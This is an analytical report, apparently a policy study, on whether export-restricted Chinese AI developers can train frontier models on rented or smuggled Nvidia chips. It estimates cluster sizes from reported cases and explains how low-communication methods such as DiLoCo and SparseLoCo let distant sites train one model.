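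After pretraining, Beam's developers used about 10,500 GB300s for roughly four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. This took more than twice as many chip-days as pretraining. For every chip that updated the model, about four or five generated attempts, and those chips can work with much less communication. At the reported ratios, only about 1,600 to 2,100 chips did the updating. Even a site like INF Tech's could hold that many, and a company might rent chips elsewhere to generate attempts, without splitting the updating across sites.

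Some renters may need to pool chips across data centers, for two reasons. First, reporters are more likely to hear about a $2.5 billion cluster than a rental of 200 chips, so the typical rented site is probably smaller than the known cases suggest. Second, a leading laboratory may want more chips than any one provider can offer. Tom's Hardware's account of K3 describes this problem, and if it is right, a restricted buyer has already joined chips across data centers to train a leading model.

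That is the most direct evidence so far that pooling can be useful to a restricted buyer, but it comes second-hand from anonymous sources. The public accounts also leave out how far apart the data centers were and how Moonshot connected them. Pooling chips from two buildings in the same city over a private fiber link would be much easier than pooling them across countries. The two providers were Chinese companies with scarce Blackwells, so the case suggests a shortage of large clusters inside China more than a shortage abroad.

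New limits on rentals could give a laboratory more reason to pool computing power from different data centers. If it may rent only part of each site, or if providers keep their Chinese business small to avoid a license requirement, its computing power will be divided among several owners, whereas before it could rent one large cluster in Malaysia. The November rule partly addresses this by counting linked data centers together.

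## Whether smuggled chips sit in clusters too small for training

The second premise of the pooling argument is that restricted buyers' chips sit in scattered clusters, each too small for a leading training run. The large rentals abroad mostly contradict it. The premise is harder to judge for smuggled chips, because dealers and prosecutors describe sales rather than how many chips end up in one building. The answer also depends on what counts as a leading run.

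### How many chips a run needs

The size of the run that a cluster can complete is:

FLOP = chips × speed × utilization × time

Speed is the chip's peak number of operations per second, and utilization is the share of that peak the run achieves. Developers have traditionally trained with 16-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak is about 989 trillion operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. At 40% utilization, 2,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform:

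2,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V3 run of December 2024, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The V3 figure comes from a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's reported chip-hours imply a utilization of about 33%, so 40% is slightly generous.

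| H100s in one cluster | FLOP in 90 days | Compared with V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9.2 × 10²³ | 0.3 times |
| 2,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 times |
| 4,800 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 times |
| 32,500 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 30 times |
| 160,000 | 4.9 × 10²⁶ | 150 times |

The last row is roughly the amount of compute used to train xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. American companies rarely disclose how much compute their training runs use, but the largest runs of 2026 very likely use more than that.

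The best Chinese models appear to need far less. A November 2026 analysis, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3 took 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with an outer range of 1,000 to 8,000 chips. It puts DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, at 2,000 to 2,500 chips. If a Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, K3 needed the equivalent of 5,000 to 7,500 H100s and about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is four times the compute used for V3 but about a fortieth of that used for Grok 4. A cluster much too small for the largest American runs can therefore still train one of China's best models.

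### Small orders and large schemes

Much of the evidence for small holdings comes from 2024 newspaper interviews with dealers, which Epoch AI collected. One dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and many sellers had only dozens of chips each month. With 300 H100s, a buyer would need almost eleven months to repeat the V3 run. The universities and institutes that C4ADS traced bought far fewer chips, 56 restricted ones in total over about six months.

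Chips that outsiders have spotted in China also tend to come in small numbers. Tom's Hardware reports that Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 B300s in China Telecom's network, enough for four servers, but could not tell where they were. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) describes a GB300 rack that Bloomberg traced to a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. Such racks normally hold 72 chips. A company, Shuoyao, had pledged the rack for a $14 million loan, and says its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". ByteDance's racks in Malaysia cost about $5 million each, so either prices in China are extremely high or the pledge covered other assets too.

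None of these sightings sets an upper limit on cluster size. A security firm may see only a few machines from a large cluster, and a loan document lists what the borrower pledged, which may not be everything it has.

Online listings suggest somewhat larger stocks. In Chinese sellers' listings that gave a quantity, Grunewald and Fist found an average of about 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for separate cards, though they warn that the data are patchy and probably unreliable. The difference matters for training because separate cards usually have slower links to each other than the chips in an eight-chip server do.

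Some single deals included enough chips for a serious training run. One dealer described an order of 2,000 chips, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3. William, the broker who supplied the appliance maker, handled 2,400 H100s, and a broker known as Mike handled 4,800. William's order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. The inspection suggests that the servers were in one place at least once, although the owner could have moved them afterward.

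The alleged schemes are much larger still. Of the roughly 157,000 chips on Epoch AI's list, cases involving fewer than 2,000 chips account for less than 3%. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for more than four-fifths. The next largest case is Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company, at about 10,000 chips. Its chief executive is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty, according to Grunewald. Investigators and reporters are more likely to notice large schemes than small ones, so small cases probably account for more than 3% of smuggled chips, but their share would have to be many times higher for small schemes to have moved most of the chips.

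### Why order size is weak evidence of cluster size

A buyer can put many small shipments in one building. A company that orders 300 chips a month will have 3,600 after a year, even though its dealer would truthfully say that each order was for 300. It could also buy from several dealers, none of whom would know the total.

Large shipments can also end up in many places. The brokers in the alleged Supermicro scheme could have sold to hundreds of customers. Grunewald identifies OBON, of Bangkok, as the firm that reportedly received the servers, and notes that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This supports the allegation that most of the servers went elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether the final buyers were few or many. If one buyer had received everything, it would have had about 141,000 H100-equivalents,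 almost enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

Interviews with dealers also leave out the buyers most likely to have big clusters. Dealers advertise to find customers, so journalists can find them too. Epoch AI points out that schemes a company arranges for its own use are much harder to learn about. A leading laboratory has the money and the motive to arrange its own smuggling, while a university that wants eight chips has little choice but to use a dealer. Reports about particular laboratories are therefore better evidence of cluster size than the average size of dealers' orders.

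### DeepSeek's reported Blackwell cluster

In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Its six sources said that the chips first went to data centers in countries allowed to buy them, and that smugglers then dismantled the servers and brought the parts into China. The operation relied on eight-chip servers, which are easier to transport and maintain, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*.

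According to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), Nvidia replied that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of it, while DeepSeek did not respond. Nvidia also said that it follows up any report of possible smuggling. Its chief executive has since acknowledged that smuggling happens, which makes the reply less persuasive but does not show that this particular account is true.

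A senior Trump administration official supported the main claim in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells and that the chips were likely clustered at its data center in Inner Mongolia (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek again did not respond. Of all the public claims about smuggled chips, this one bears most directly on the second premise, because it places a leading laboratory's chips at a single site. The location seems to have been partly an inference, since the official called it only "likely".

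DeepSeek released V4 two months later without saying whether it had used Nvidia chips, as The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* notes. Huawei said that V4-Flash, the smaller version, was trained partly on Huawei chips.

Outsiders could then test the published model files for evidence of the chips used. A developer fills a new model with random numbers before training it, and the pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of the pattern survive training. Unemployment Labs searched for the combination of chip and starting values that would reproduce those traces. V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, while V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, which belong to the same generation but have 152 cores instead of 148. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Even the weakest reported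 test result was far stronger than chance would explain.

This is good evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells. It directly identifies only the chips that created the starting values, though a developer would normally train on the same kind. It doesn't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got them, because a rented cluster abroad would leave the same traces as a smuggled one in Inner Mongolia. The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V4-Pro fits the "several thousand" in The Information's report, and it is based on the size of the model and its training data, not on anonymous sources.

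The type of server matches less closely. B200s and B300s normally come in the eight-chip servers that the smugglers reportedly preferred, but GB200s and GB300s normally come in racks of 72 chips. DeepSeek may have obtained racks too, or rented them.

The same detail makes it less certain that Moonshot trained K3 by connecting eight-chip servers across data centers, which is the best reported example of a restricted buyer pooling chips. K3 matched the GB200 or GB300, so Moonshot probably began training on racks of those chips. It could still have used eight-chip servers for later stages, or connected racks at several sites. The match is also evidence against the claim that Moonshot trained K3 entirely on H200s.

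### The planned data centers in western China

Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 data centers in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai. Most of the chips were to go into a single compound in Xinjiang. Bloomberg based its report on investment approvals, tender documents and company filings.

If the companies had divided the chips evenly, each data center would have had about 2,900, enough to match V3 within two months. The compound would have had at least 57,500. If those were H100s on one network, they could complete a run of about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, well above anything in the reports on DeepSeek or Moonshot.

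But an approval shows only what a company said it would build. A developer that wants land and cheap electricity has a reason to promise the best chips even if it can't get them. The plan would also have needed about two-thirds of all the chips smuggled into China in 2024, going by Epoch AI's median estimate. The documents are good evidence that Chinese developers wanted large clusters of restricted chips, but weak evidence that they have them.

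### What limits the size of a smuggled cluster

To train a model together, 2,000 chips in one building also need a network. Smuggled servers include fast links between their own chips, but the switches that connect servers are separate equipment and may not come with them. In a common design with 64-port switches, each switch in the first layer uses 32 ports for chips and 32 for the second layer. Two layers can connect 64² ÷ 2 = 2,048 chips at full speed, using 96 switches. A larger cluster needs bigger switches, a third layer or slower connections.

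This raises the cost of a big cluster, but probably doesn't prevent one. Chinese companies such as Huawei make data center switches, so a buyer doesn't have to smuggle them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s despite their slower links. Its parent company, High-Flyer, had spent about $180 million on two data centers by mid-2022, according to CSIS, and had more than 10,000 A100s when only four other Chinese companies had as many. A laboratory with such facilities can add smuggled servers to a site that already has electricity, cooling and experienced staff, while a new buyer has to arrange all three first.

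Repairs become more of a problem as the cluster grows. Because the chips synchronize at every step, one failure can stop the whole run until engineers restart it from a saved copy. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s, more than half caused by GPU problems. At the same rate, a cluster of 2,000 would have about 85 interruptions in 90 days, around 50 of them involving a GPU. Even if all 50 ruined a chip, the owner would lose only 2.5% of the cluster.

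Nvidia does not service smuggled products, and it has argued that building data centers from them makes no technical or economic sense. But Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing restricted Nvidia chips, one of them up to 500 a month. A buyer can also keep spare servers and take parts from broken ones. The lack of official support probably makes a cluster of a few thousand chips more expensive and less reliable, and it could be a serious obstacle for a cluster of 50,000.

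Having to mix chip models is the most awkward limit for a buyer who collects small lots. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 H100s and 1,000 B200s, and each B200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the B200s spend most of their time waiting and the cluster performs like 2,000 H100s. If the work were divided perfectly, it would perform like 3,500. Engineers can recover some of the lost performance, but the chips also differ in memory and in the number formats they handle best, which makes the work harder to divide.

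Combining Nvidia and Huawei chips is harder still, because they run different software. DeepSeek said in its V4 report that it had verified its method of spreading a model over many chips on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026). This shows that the method works on each platform, but not necessarily in a single run that uses both.

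Laboratories can avoid much of the difficulty by giving different chips different jobs. Moonshot seems to have done this with Kimi K2.7-Code. Most of the model matches the pattern of Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H800, while a small part matches that of the newer B200 or B300. Moonshot apparently reused an older model and added to it using newer chips.

### How far the second premise holds

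In the cases that matter most, smuggled chips probably sit in clusters large enough for a training run the size of V4-Pro or K3. DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have had access to enough Blackwells, and a US official placed DeepSeek's at one site. MiniMax and Ant Group have released models that match Blackwells, with training runs estimated at 500 to 1,650 chips. The newest Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu models that Unemployment Labs could read match Hopper chips. Those may be H800s bought lawfully before the October 2023 rule, so these companies may not have needed smuggled chips for training.

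The premise that smuggled chips sit in clusters too small for training looks much stronger for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP and above. Apart from the unconfirmed compound in Xinjiang, none of the clusters in these reports comes near the required 32,500 H100s, or about 13,000 Blackwells. The top of the range for K3 is 8,000 Blackwells, which is still well short. The premise also holds for small owners, such as a company with 300 chips that wants to train its own V3.

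Most smuggled chips could be scattered even if the leading laboratories have clusters large enough for training. The five Blackwell-era models for which Unemployment Labs gives estimates needed about 6,600 to 9,250 chips in total, or at most about 23,000 H100-equivalents. Even if all of these chips were smuggled, they would make up less than 4% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The public evidence does not show how the other smuggled chips are grouped.

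A laboratory that already had 3,000 Blackwells could move from K3's scale to 10²⁶ by joining its cluster to three or four others of about the same size. That would be far easier to organize than a run across scattered lots held by hundreds of small owners.

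## How low-communication training joins distant clusters

Developers who train one model at several sites have to keep its copies in sync. The connection speed they need depends on how much data the sites exchange and how often. In ordinary training, the sites exchange a full set of updates at every step, which requires a dedicated fiber network. Low-communication methods can cut this traffic about 400-fold, which is enough to let a few clusters, each the size that DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly use, train a model together over a rented line.

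### Ordinary data parallelism

In data parallelism, each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the training text. From that text it calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the model's errors. The sites then average their gradients and make the same change to every copy, so the copies stay identical and the result is the same as if one machine had processed all the text.

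Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and each site has 600 H100s. If a site processes 4 million tokens per step, the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which take about ten seconds at 40% utilization. The gradient takes up 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, in 16-bit numbers. Sending it every ten seconds requires 160 gigabits per second.

That figure is for one copy of the gradient sent per site. The standard procedure is a ring all-reduce, in which sites pass partial sums around a ring and each of *n* sites sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* copies. That is one copy per site with two sites and 1.75 with eight, which raises the requirement for eight sites to 280 gigabits per second.

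An enterprise internet connection carries perhaps 10 gigabits per second. At that speed, the two-site exchange would take 160 seconds, so the chips would sit idle for that long after every ten seconds of computation.

A rich company can build faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run that trains a 72-trillion-parameter model with ordinary data parallelism at 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The links would have to carry 6 million gigabits per second, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centers would cost to build. Distance is a minor problem, since a signal crosses the whole network in 24 milliseconds. A restricted buyer whose chips sit in other companies' buildings would find it much harder to lay its own fiber.

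### The DiLoCo algorithm

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed letting each site train alone for many steps between exchanges. They adapted the idea from federated learning, in which phones and other devices train a shared model without handing over their data. With *k* sites, *H* local steps and shared parameters θ, one round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts from the same θ.
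2. Site *i* trains for *H* steps on its own data and ends with parameters θᵢ. It uses AdamW, a standard optimizer (a procedure for turning gradients into parameter changes).
3. The site calculates how far its parameters have moved: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) ÷ *k*.
5. They update a running sum of past differences, *m* ← β*m* + Δ, and use it to change the shared parameters: θ ← θ − α(Δ + β*m*).

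The sites exchange data only in step 4. In step 5 they treat the averaged difference as if it were a gradient, so researchers call it an outer gradient or pseudo-gradient. The running sum *m* is the momentum, which moves the model further when successive outer gradients point the same way. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives α = 0.7 and β = 0.9 as the standard settings.

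For example, a parameter might start at 1.00 at both sites and, after *H* steps, be 0.94 at one and 0.90 at the other. The differences are 0.06 and 0.10, which average 0.08, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. With momentum starting from zero, DiLoCo subtracts 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.106, giving 0.894. If the next round also has an average difference of 0.08, the parameter falls by about 0.152.

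DiLoCo includes ordinary data parallelism as a special case. If *H* is 1 and each site takes a plain gradient step, averaging the differences amounts to averaging the gradients. With a larger *H*, the sites communicate less, but the procedure is no longer equivalent to training on one machine.

AdamW also keeps two running averages for every parameter. Each site keeps its own averages from round to round, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains, and does not send them. Sending them as well would triple the traffic.

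### How much bandwidth the sites need

The 100-billion-parameter example changes a great deal if the sites exchange updates every 100 steps and use four bits per number instead of 16. An update then fills 50 gigabytes, and the sites have 1,000 seconds in which to send it:

| Method | Data per exchange | Time between exchanges | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits | 200 GB | 10 seconds | 160 Gbit/s |
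| *H* = 100, 16 bits | 200 GB | 1,000 seconds | 1.6 Gbit/s |
| *H* = 100, 4 bits | 50 GB | 1,000 seconds | 0.4 Gbit/s |
| *H* = 500, 4 bits | 50 GB | 5,000 seconds | 0.08 Gbit/s |

These are again one-copy figures, so a ring of eight sites would need 0.7 gigabits per second in the third row.

In the four-bit format that Google's researchers use, one bit gives the sign and three give the exponent, so each number becomes a positive or negative power of two. Training works despite such coarse rounding because the sites round only the differences they send. They train at higher precision and add up the received differences in 32-bit numbers.

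The requirement also depends on the site. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, the average rate is:

rate = bits × chips × speed ÷ (6 × tokens × *H*)

Here "bits" is the number of bits sent per parameter, "speed" is the operations per second each chip achieves, and "tokens" is the number of tokens the site processes per step. Model size cancels out because doubling it doubles both the data to send and the time each step takes. A site with ten times as many chips needs a line ten times as fast, unless it also processes more tokens per step.

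The formula underestimates traffic for the leading Chinese models. DeepSeek's V3, for example, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but the sites must exchange all of them, so it needs about 18 times as much traffic per operation as the formula gives.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model like V3 at four sites, each with 3,000 Blackwell chips, or about 7,500 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives V3's maximum batch, the text processed in one step, as 63 million tokens. Split across the sites, that is about 16 million each. At 40% utilization, a step would take a little over a second. With four-bit updates, each site would need to send about 23 gigabits per second if *H* = 100, or less than 5 if *H* = 500.

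Ordinary data parallelism would take about 9,000 gigabits per second at the same sites. Even that would fit on one pair of optical fibers, which can carry about 51,000 gigabits per second with the equipment in Epoch AI's 23-site example. A well-connected Chinese laboratory with a few large clusters and access to unused fiber might therefore not need DiLoCo. The low-communication methods matter more for a buyer that has to rely on its sites' existing connections.

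### Sending the model in parts

DiLoCo lowers the average traffic but concentrates it in bursts. In the four-bit example, the sites train for 1,000 seconds and then all send 50 gigabytes at once. On a line of one gigabit per second, the transfer takes 400 seconds, and if the chips wait for it, they are idle 29% of the time.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into parts and exchanges them on a staggered schedule. Each part still goes through *H* local steps between exchanges. With two parts and an *H* of 100, the sites exchange one part at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350.

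A 108-layer model split into groups of three layers has 36 parts. If the parts are equal in size, each takes up about 1.4 gigabytes at four bits per number. The sites have about 28 seconds to send each part before the next, and can send it in about 11 seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second line.

The sites also keep training while a part is in transit. When the combined version arrives a few steps later, each site blends it with its own newer version or adopts it outright. The chips rarely wait, provided the transfer finishes within the allotted steps. Douillard and colleagues advise a limit of five steps, because a longer overlap saved little more time. In their simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, a link of between 1 and 5 gigabits per second kept the chips computing 95% of the time, while ordinary data parallelism needed about 300 gigabits per second.

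Dividing the model also seems important for stability. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports test runs that overlapped training with an exchange of the whole model and broke down after several hundred steps. The researchers had to write their own code for the overlap because Google had not released its code. A buyer would have to do the same, which should be well within the ability of the leading Chinese laboratories.

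### Compression with error feedback

A site can reduce the traffic further by sending only the largest differences. A parameter that needs a small change in every round might then never get one. Error feedback prevents this by saving the unsent differences and adding them to the next round's.

Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combine error feedback with DiLoCo in a method called SparseLoCo. Each site keeps a buffer *e* of unsent changes, which starts at zero:

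1. Add the new differences to the old buffer: *e* ← β*e* + Δᵢ, with β = 0.95.
2. Choose the largest entries in each block of 4,096, round them to two bits and send them.
3. Subtract what was sent from the buffer.

If a parameter has a difference of 0.010 in every round, its buffer entry grows from 0.010 to 0.0195 and then to about 0.0285. Eventually the entry is large enough to be among those the site sends.

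The buffer accumulates past differences much as DiLoCo's momentum does, so SparseLoCo drops the separate momentum step. Sarfi and colleagues found that adding this kind of selection to DiLoCo without removing the momentum worked badly.

In one of their configurations, each site sends about 3% of the entries. An update for a 512-million-parameter model takes 17 megabytes, including the positions of the chosen entries. At the same ratio, the 100-billion-parameter model would need 3.4 gigabytes per exchange, or about 0.03 gigabits per second on average with *H* = 100. The saving shrinks as more sites join, because different sites choose different entries. In a ring, each site therefore has to receive every other site's message, whereas ordinary DiLoCo passes along sums of a fixed size.

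Other methods select or compress the data differently. *DiLoCoX* (2025) approximates each large table of differences by the product of two thin ones, then rounds the result and keeps the error in a buffer. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, using two thin tables of 4,096 by 64 reduces the number of entries 32-fold, from about 16.8 million to about 524,000. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity* describes a version for reinforcement learning in which a site sends only the changes large enough to alter a parameter's 16-bit value.

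### Learners that do not wait for each other

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all sites to train in step, so one slow or broken site can hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind, 2026) removes this requirement. Each site, or "learner", trains continuously at its own pace. A central program, the "syncer", collects each site's version of one part of the model at a time, combines them and sends back the result. The syncer runs on ordinary processors and does not need AI chips.

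The syncer waits for a minimum number of learners to report, which can be as low as one, then uses any spare time to wait for more. Suppose a step takes 10 seconds and an exchange may last two steps. If the first report takes 3 seconds to arrive and the transfer takes 11, that leaves 6 seconds of slack, most of which the syncer can spend waiting for slower learners. It leaves out any learner that misses the window, and that learner continues training.

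The team also had to decide how much each learner's update should count. Its formula is:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

The token and step counts both start from when the learner last received that part of the model. If two learners use batches of the same size but one takes half as many steps, the slower one gets half the weight. If they take the same number of steps but one uses batches half as large, that learner gets a quarter of the weight, because it processes half as many tokens and the formula also treats small batches as lower in quality.

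This design suits a restricted buyer with unreliable hardware. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a run on 12,000 chips would have nearly six interruptions a day. With four decoupled learners, each interruption would stop a quarter of the chips instead of the whole run.

A site needs a much faster line to rejoin after a long outage than it does to train. It has to copy the current parameters and both of AdamW's running averages from another learner. At 32 bits per number, that is 1.2 terabytes for the 100-billion-parameter model. The system allows at most *H* steps for the transfer before the other learners have to wait. With *H* = 100 and ten-second steps, the transfer needs 9.6 gigabits per second, 24 times the rate for the training updates. A buyer with a slower line could accept the delay or carry on without the site.

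Decoupled learners can also use different chips, so a buyer could put its H100s at one site and its B200s at another instead of mixing them in one cluster. Google DeepMind did this with two generations of its TPU chips. The slowest learners trailed the fastest by 18%, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation. The speed gap between an H100 and a B200 is much bigger.

The method has run on real long-distance connections as well as in simulation. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

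### Every site must hold the whole model

All these methods assume that each site has enough memory for a full copy of the model and its optimizer state. The parameters and AdamW's two running averages take 12 bytes per parameter in 32-bit numbers. DiLoCo adds the shared parameters from the last exchange and the momentum, for a total of 20 bytes. At 80 gigabytes per H100, each site needs at least this many chips:

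| Model | Parameters | H100s at 12 bytes | H100s at 20 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 100 billion | 15 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 101 | 168 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 420 | 700 |

In practice a site needs more than this, because the chips must also store intermediate results. Developers can lower the number by keeping part of the data in smaller formats or by using newer chips, which have more memory. With Streaming DiLoCo, a site can keep the two extra copies in the servers' ordinary memory and load only the part it is exchanging, which brings the requirement close to the figure in the 12-byte column.

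The memory limit hardly matters for clusters of several thousand chips. But 300 H100s at one site could hold V3 but not K3, and a single eight-chip server could hold a model of at most about 53 billion parameters. If Moonshot joined eight-chip servers across data centers to train K3, as The Information reported, it would have needed many servers in each data center or a way to split the model between data centers.

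Splitting the model across sites avoids the limit but creates much more traffic. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes the main ways to do it. In one of them, pipeline parallelism, each site holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. A 100-billion-parameter model might represent each token with about 10,000 numbers between layers. If 4 million tokens cross from one site to the next every ten seconds in 16-bit numbers, the link must carry 64 gigabits per second, and as much again in the other direction when the sites calculate gradients. This is 160 times the DiLoCo figure in each direction.

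Tensor parallelism is even less practical, because it splits individual tables of numbers across chips, which must exchange results after every one or two multiplications. A signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers by fiber. With 108 layers and four exchanges per layer, this delay alone would add more than two seconds to every training step, regardless of the link's bandwidth.

Kryś and colleagues list as an open question whether these kinds of parallelism can achieve savings like DiLoCo's. There has been some progress with pipelines. The company Pluralis compresses the results passed between layers by up to 100 times, and has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. In the example above, such compression would reduce the traffic to 0.64 gigabits per second in each direction. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) applies SparseLoCo separately to each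 stage of a divided model, which reduces the traffic between copies of the same stage. Nobody has shown that either approach works for a model the size of K3.

### Why copies drift apart

During the *H* local steps, each copy learns from different text, so the copies' weights drift somewhat apart. If *H* is small, the weights remain close and their average is a good model. As *H* grows, they drift further apart, and the average may be worse than a single model trained on all the text. In the original DiLoCo tests, quality declined only slightly up to an *H* of about 1,000.

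More sites make the problem worse. Google DeepMind found that the updates from different learners are almost perpendicular to each other. If two people each walk one kilometer, one north and one east, the average of their positions is only 0.71 kilometers from the start. The average of *M* perpendicular updates of equal length is 1/√*M* as long as each update, which is 50% for four sites and 25% for 16. Developers can retune the outer step to compensate. The Google team instead averages the lengths and directions of the updates separately, so that the combined step keeps its full length. The sites' updates still point in different directions, however.

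Rounding can cause a different kind of drift. If the central program applies a precise update while the sites apply the rounded version they received, the small differences add up. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated this on a very small model with four-bit updates, and the loss of quality grew from about 2% after 40 rounds to 86% after 640. The loss disappeared when the central program applied the same rounded update. Transmission errors differ from site to site, so correcting them still requires an occasional exact copy of the parameters.

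The total batch also limits the number of sites. Beyond a certain size, processing more text per step brings sharply diminishing returns, so adding sites eventually means giving each one less text. If a laboratory spread the V3-like run over forty sites of 300 Blackwells instead of four sites of 3,000, each site would have a tenth as many chips and process a tenth as many tokens per step. Each of the forty sites would still need as fast a line as each of the four, according to the formula for the average rate.

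## What training across distant sites costs in speed and quality

Low-communication methods let distant sites train one model over ordinary lines, but the sites get less done than the same chips would in one cluster. Part of this distance penalty is idle time, when chips wait for data from other sites. Another part is extra computation, because the combined model may need more training to match one trained in a single place. The rest is the operating burden of running several sites at once. A simple formula covers idle time and extra computation:

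useful chips = total chips × share of time spent computing ÷ extra-computation factor

For example, if four sites spend 95% of their time computing and need 6% more computation than a single cluster would, together they match a single cluster with about 90% as many chips.

### Idle time

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large test of training over the public internet. The 2024 test used DiLoCo to train a model of 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s. Thirty companies and individuals lent the chips, which sat in groups of eight on three continents. Each group trained alone for about 38 minutes and then spent one to seven minutes exchanging updates. The chips were computing 83% of the time when the groups were spread across continents, and 96% when all the groups were in the United States.

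These times are roughly what the line speeds imply. At one byte per parameter, each of 14 groups in a ring sends about 19 gigabytes per exchange. That takes five minutes at 0.5 gigabits per second and less than 40 seconds at 4 gigabits per second, the fastest speed available. Overall, the chips achieved 36 to 41% of their peak speed. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of distributed training, reports that Meta reached 38 to 43% when it trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s.

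*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger run over the internet, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model with up to 20 participants at a time. Most participants had eight B200 chips each. Anyone could join, and a blockchain-based system scored and rewarded their contributions. Using the SparseLoCo method, participants trained for 20 minutes and then waited about 70 seconds to exchange updates, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing.

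The chips probably spent less than 94.5% of the time computing. Lidin and colleagues assume that each participant can download at no more than 500 megabits per second and upload at no more than 110. A compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, and each participant has to download up to 19 of them. Over one such connection, the exchange would take about 12 minutes, and the chips would compute only about 60% of the time. The 70 seconds would make sense if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight chips, giving each participant about 4 gigabits per second for downloads.

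The figure also counts the whole 20 minutes as computing time, regardless of how hard the chips were working. A participant processed about 11.8 million tokens in that time, just over a fifth of what eight B200s could process at peak speed. Distance is probably not the main reason, because the model barely fitted on eight chips and the software had to move data on and off them in every round.

Google's 12-billion-parameter run with Decoupled DiLoCo had almost no idle time. It used eight learners: three in the western United States, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that a training step took about as long as it did with all eight in one data center, because each exchange between learners finished while the chips were computing the next step.

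Douillard says this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training. The paper calls that comparison "somewhat contrived" because the team used only the minimum bandwidth available, and a company planning a large run would reserve more. The comparison with training at a single site is more useful.

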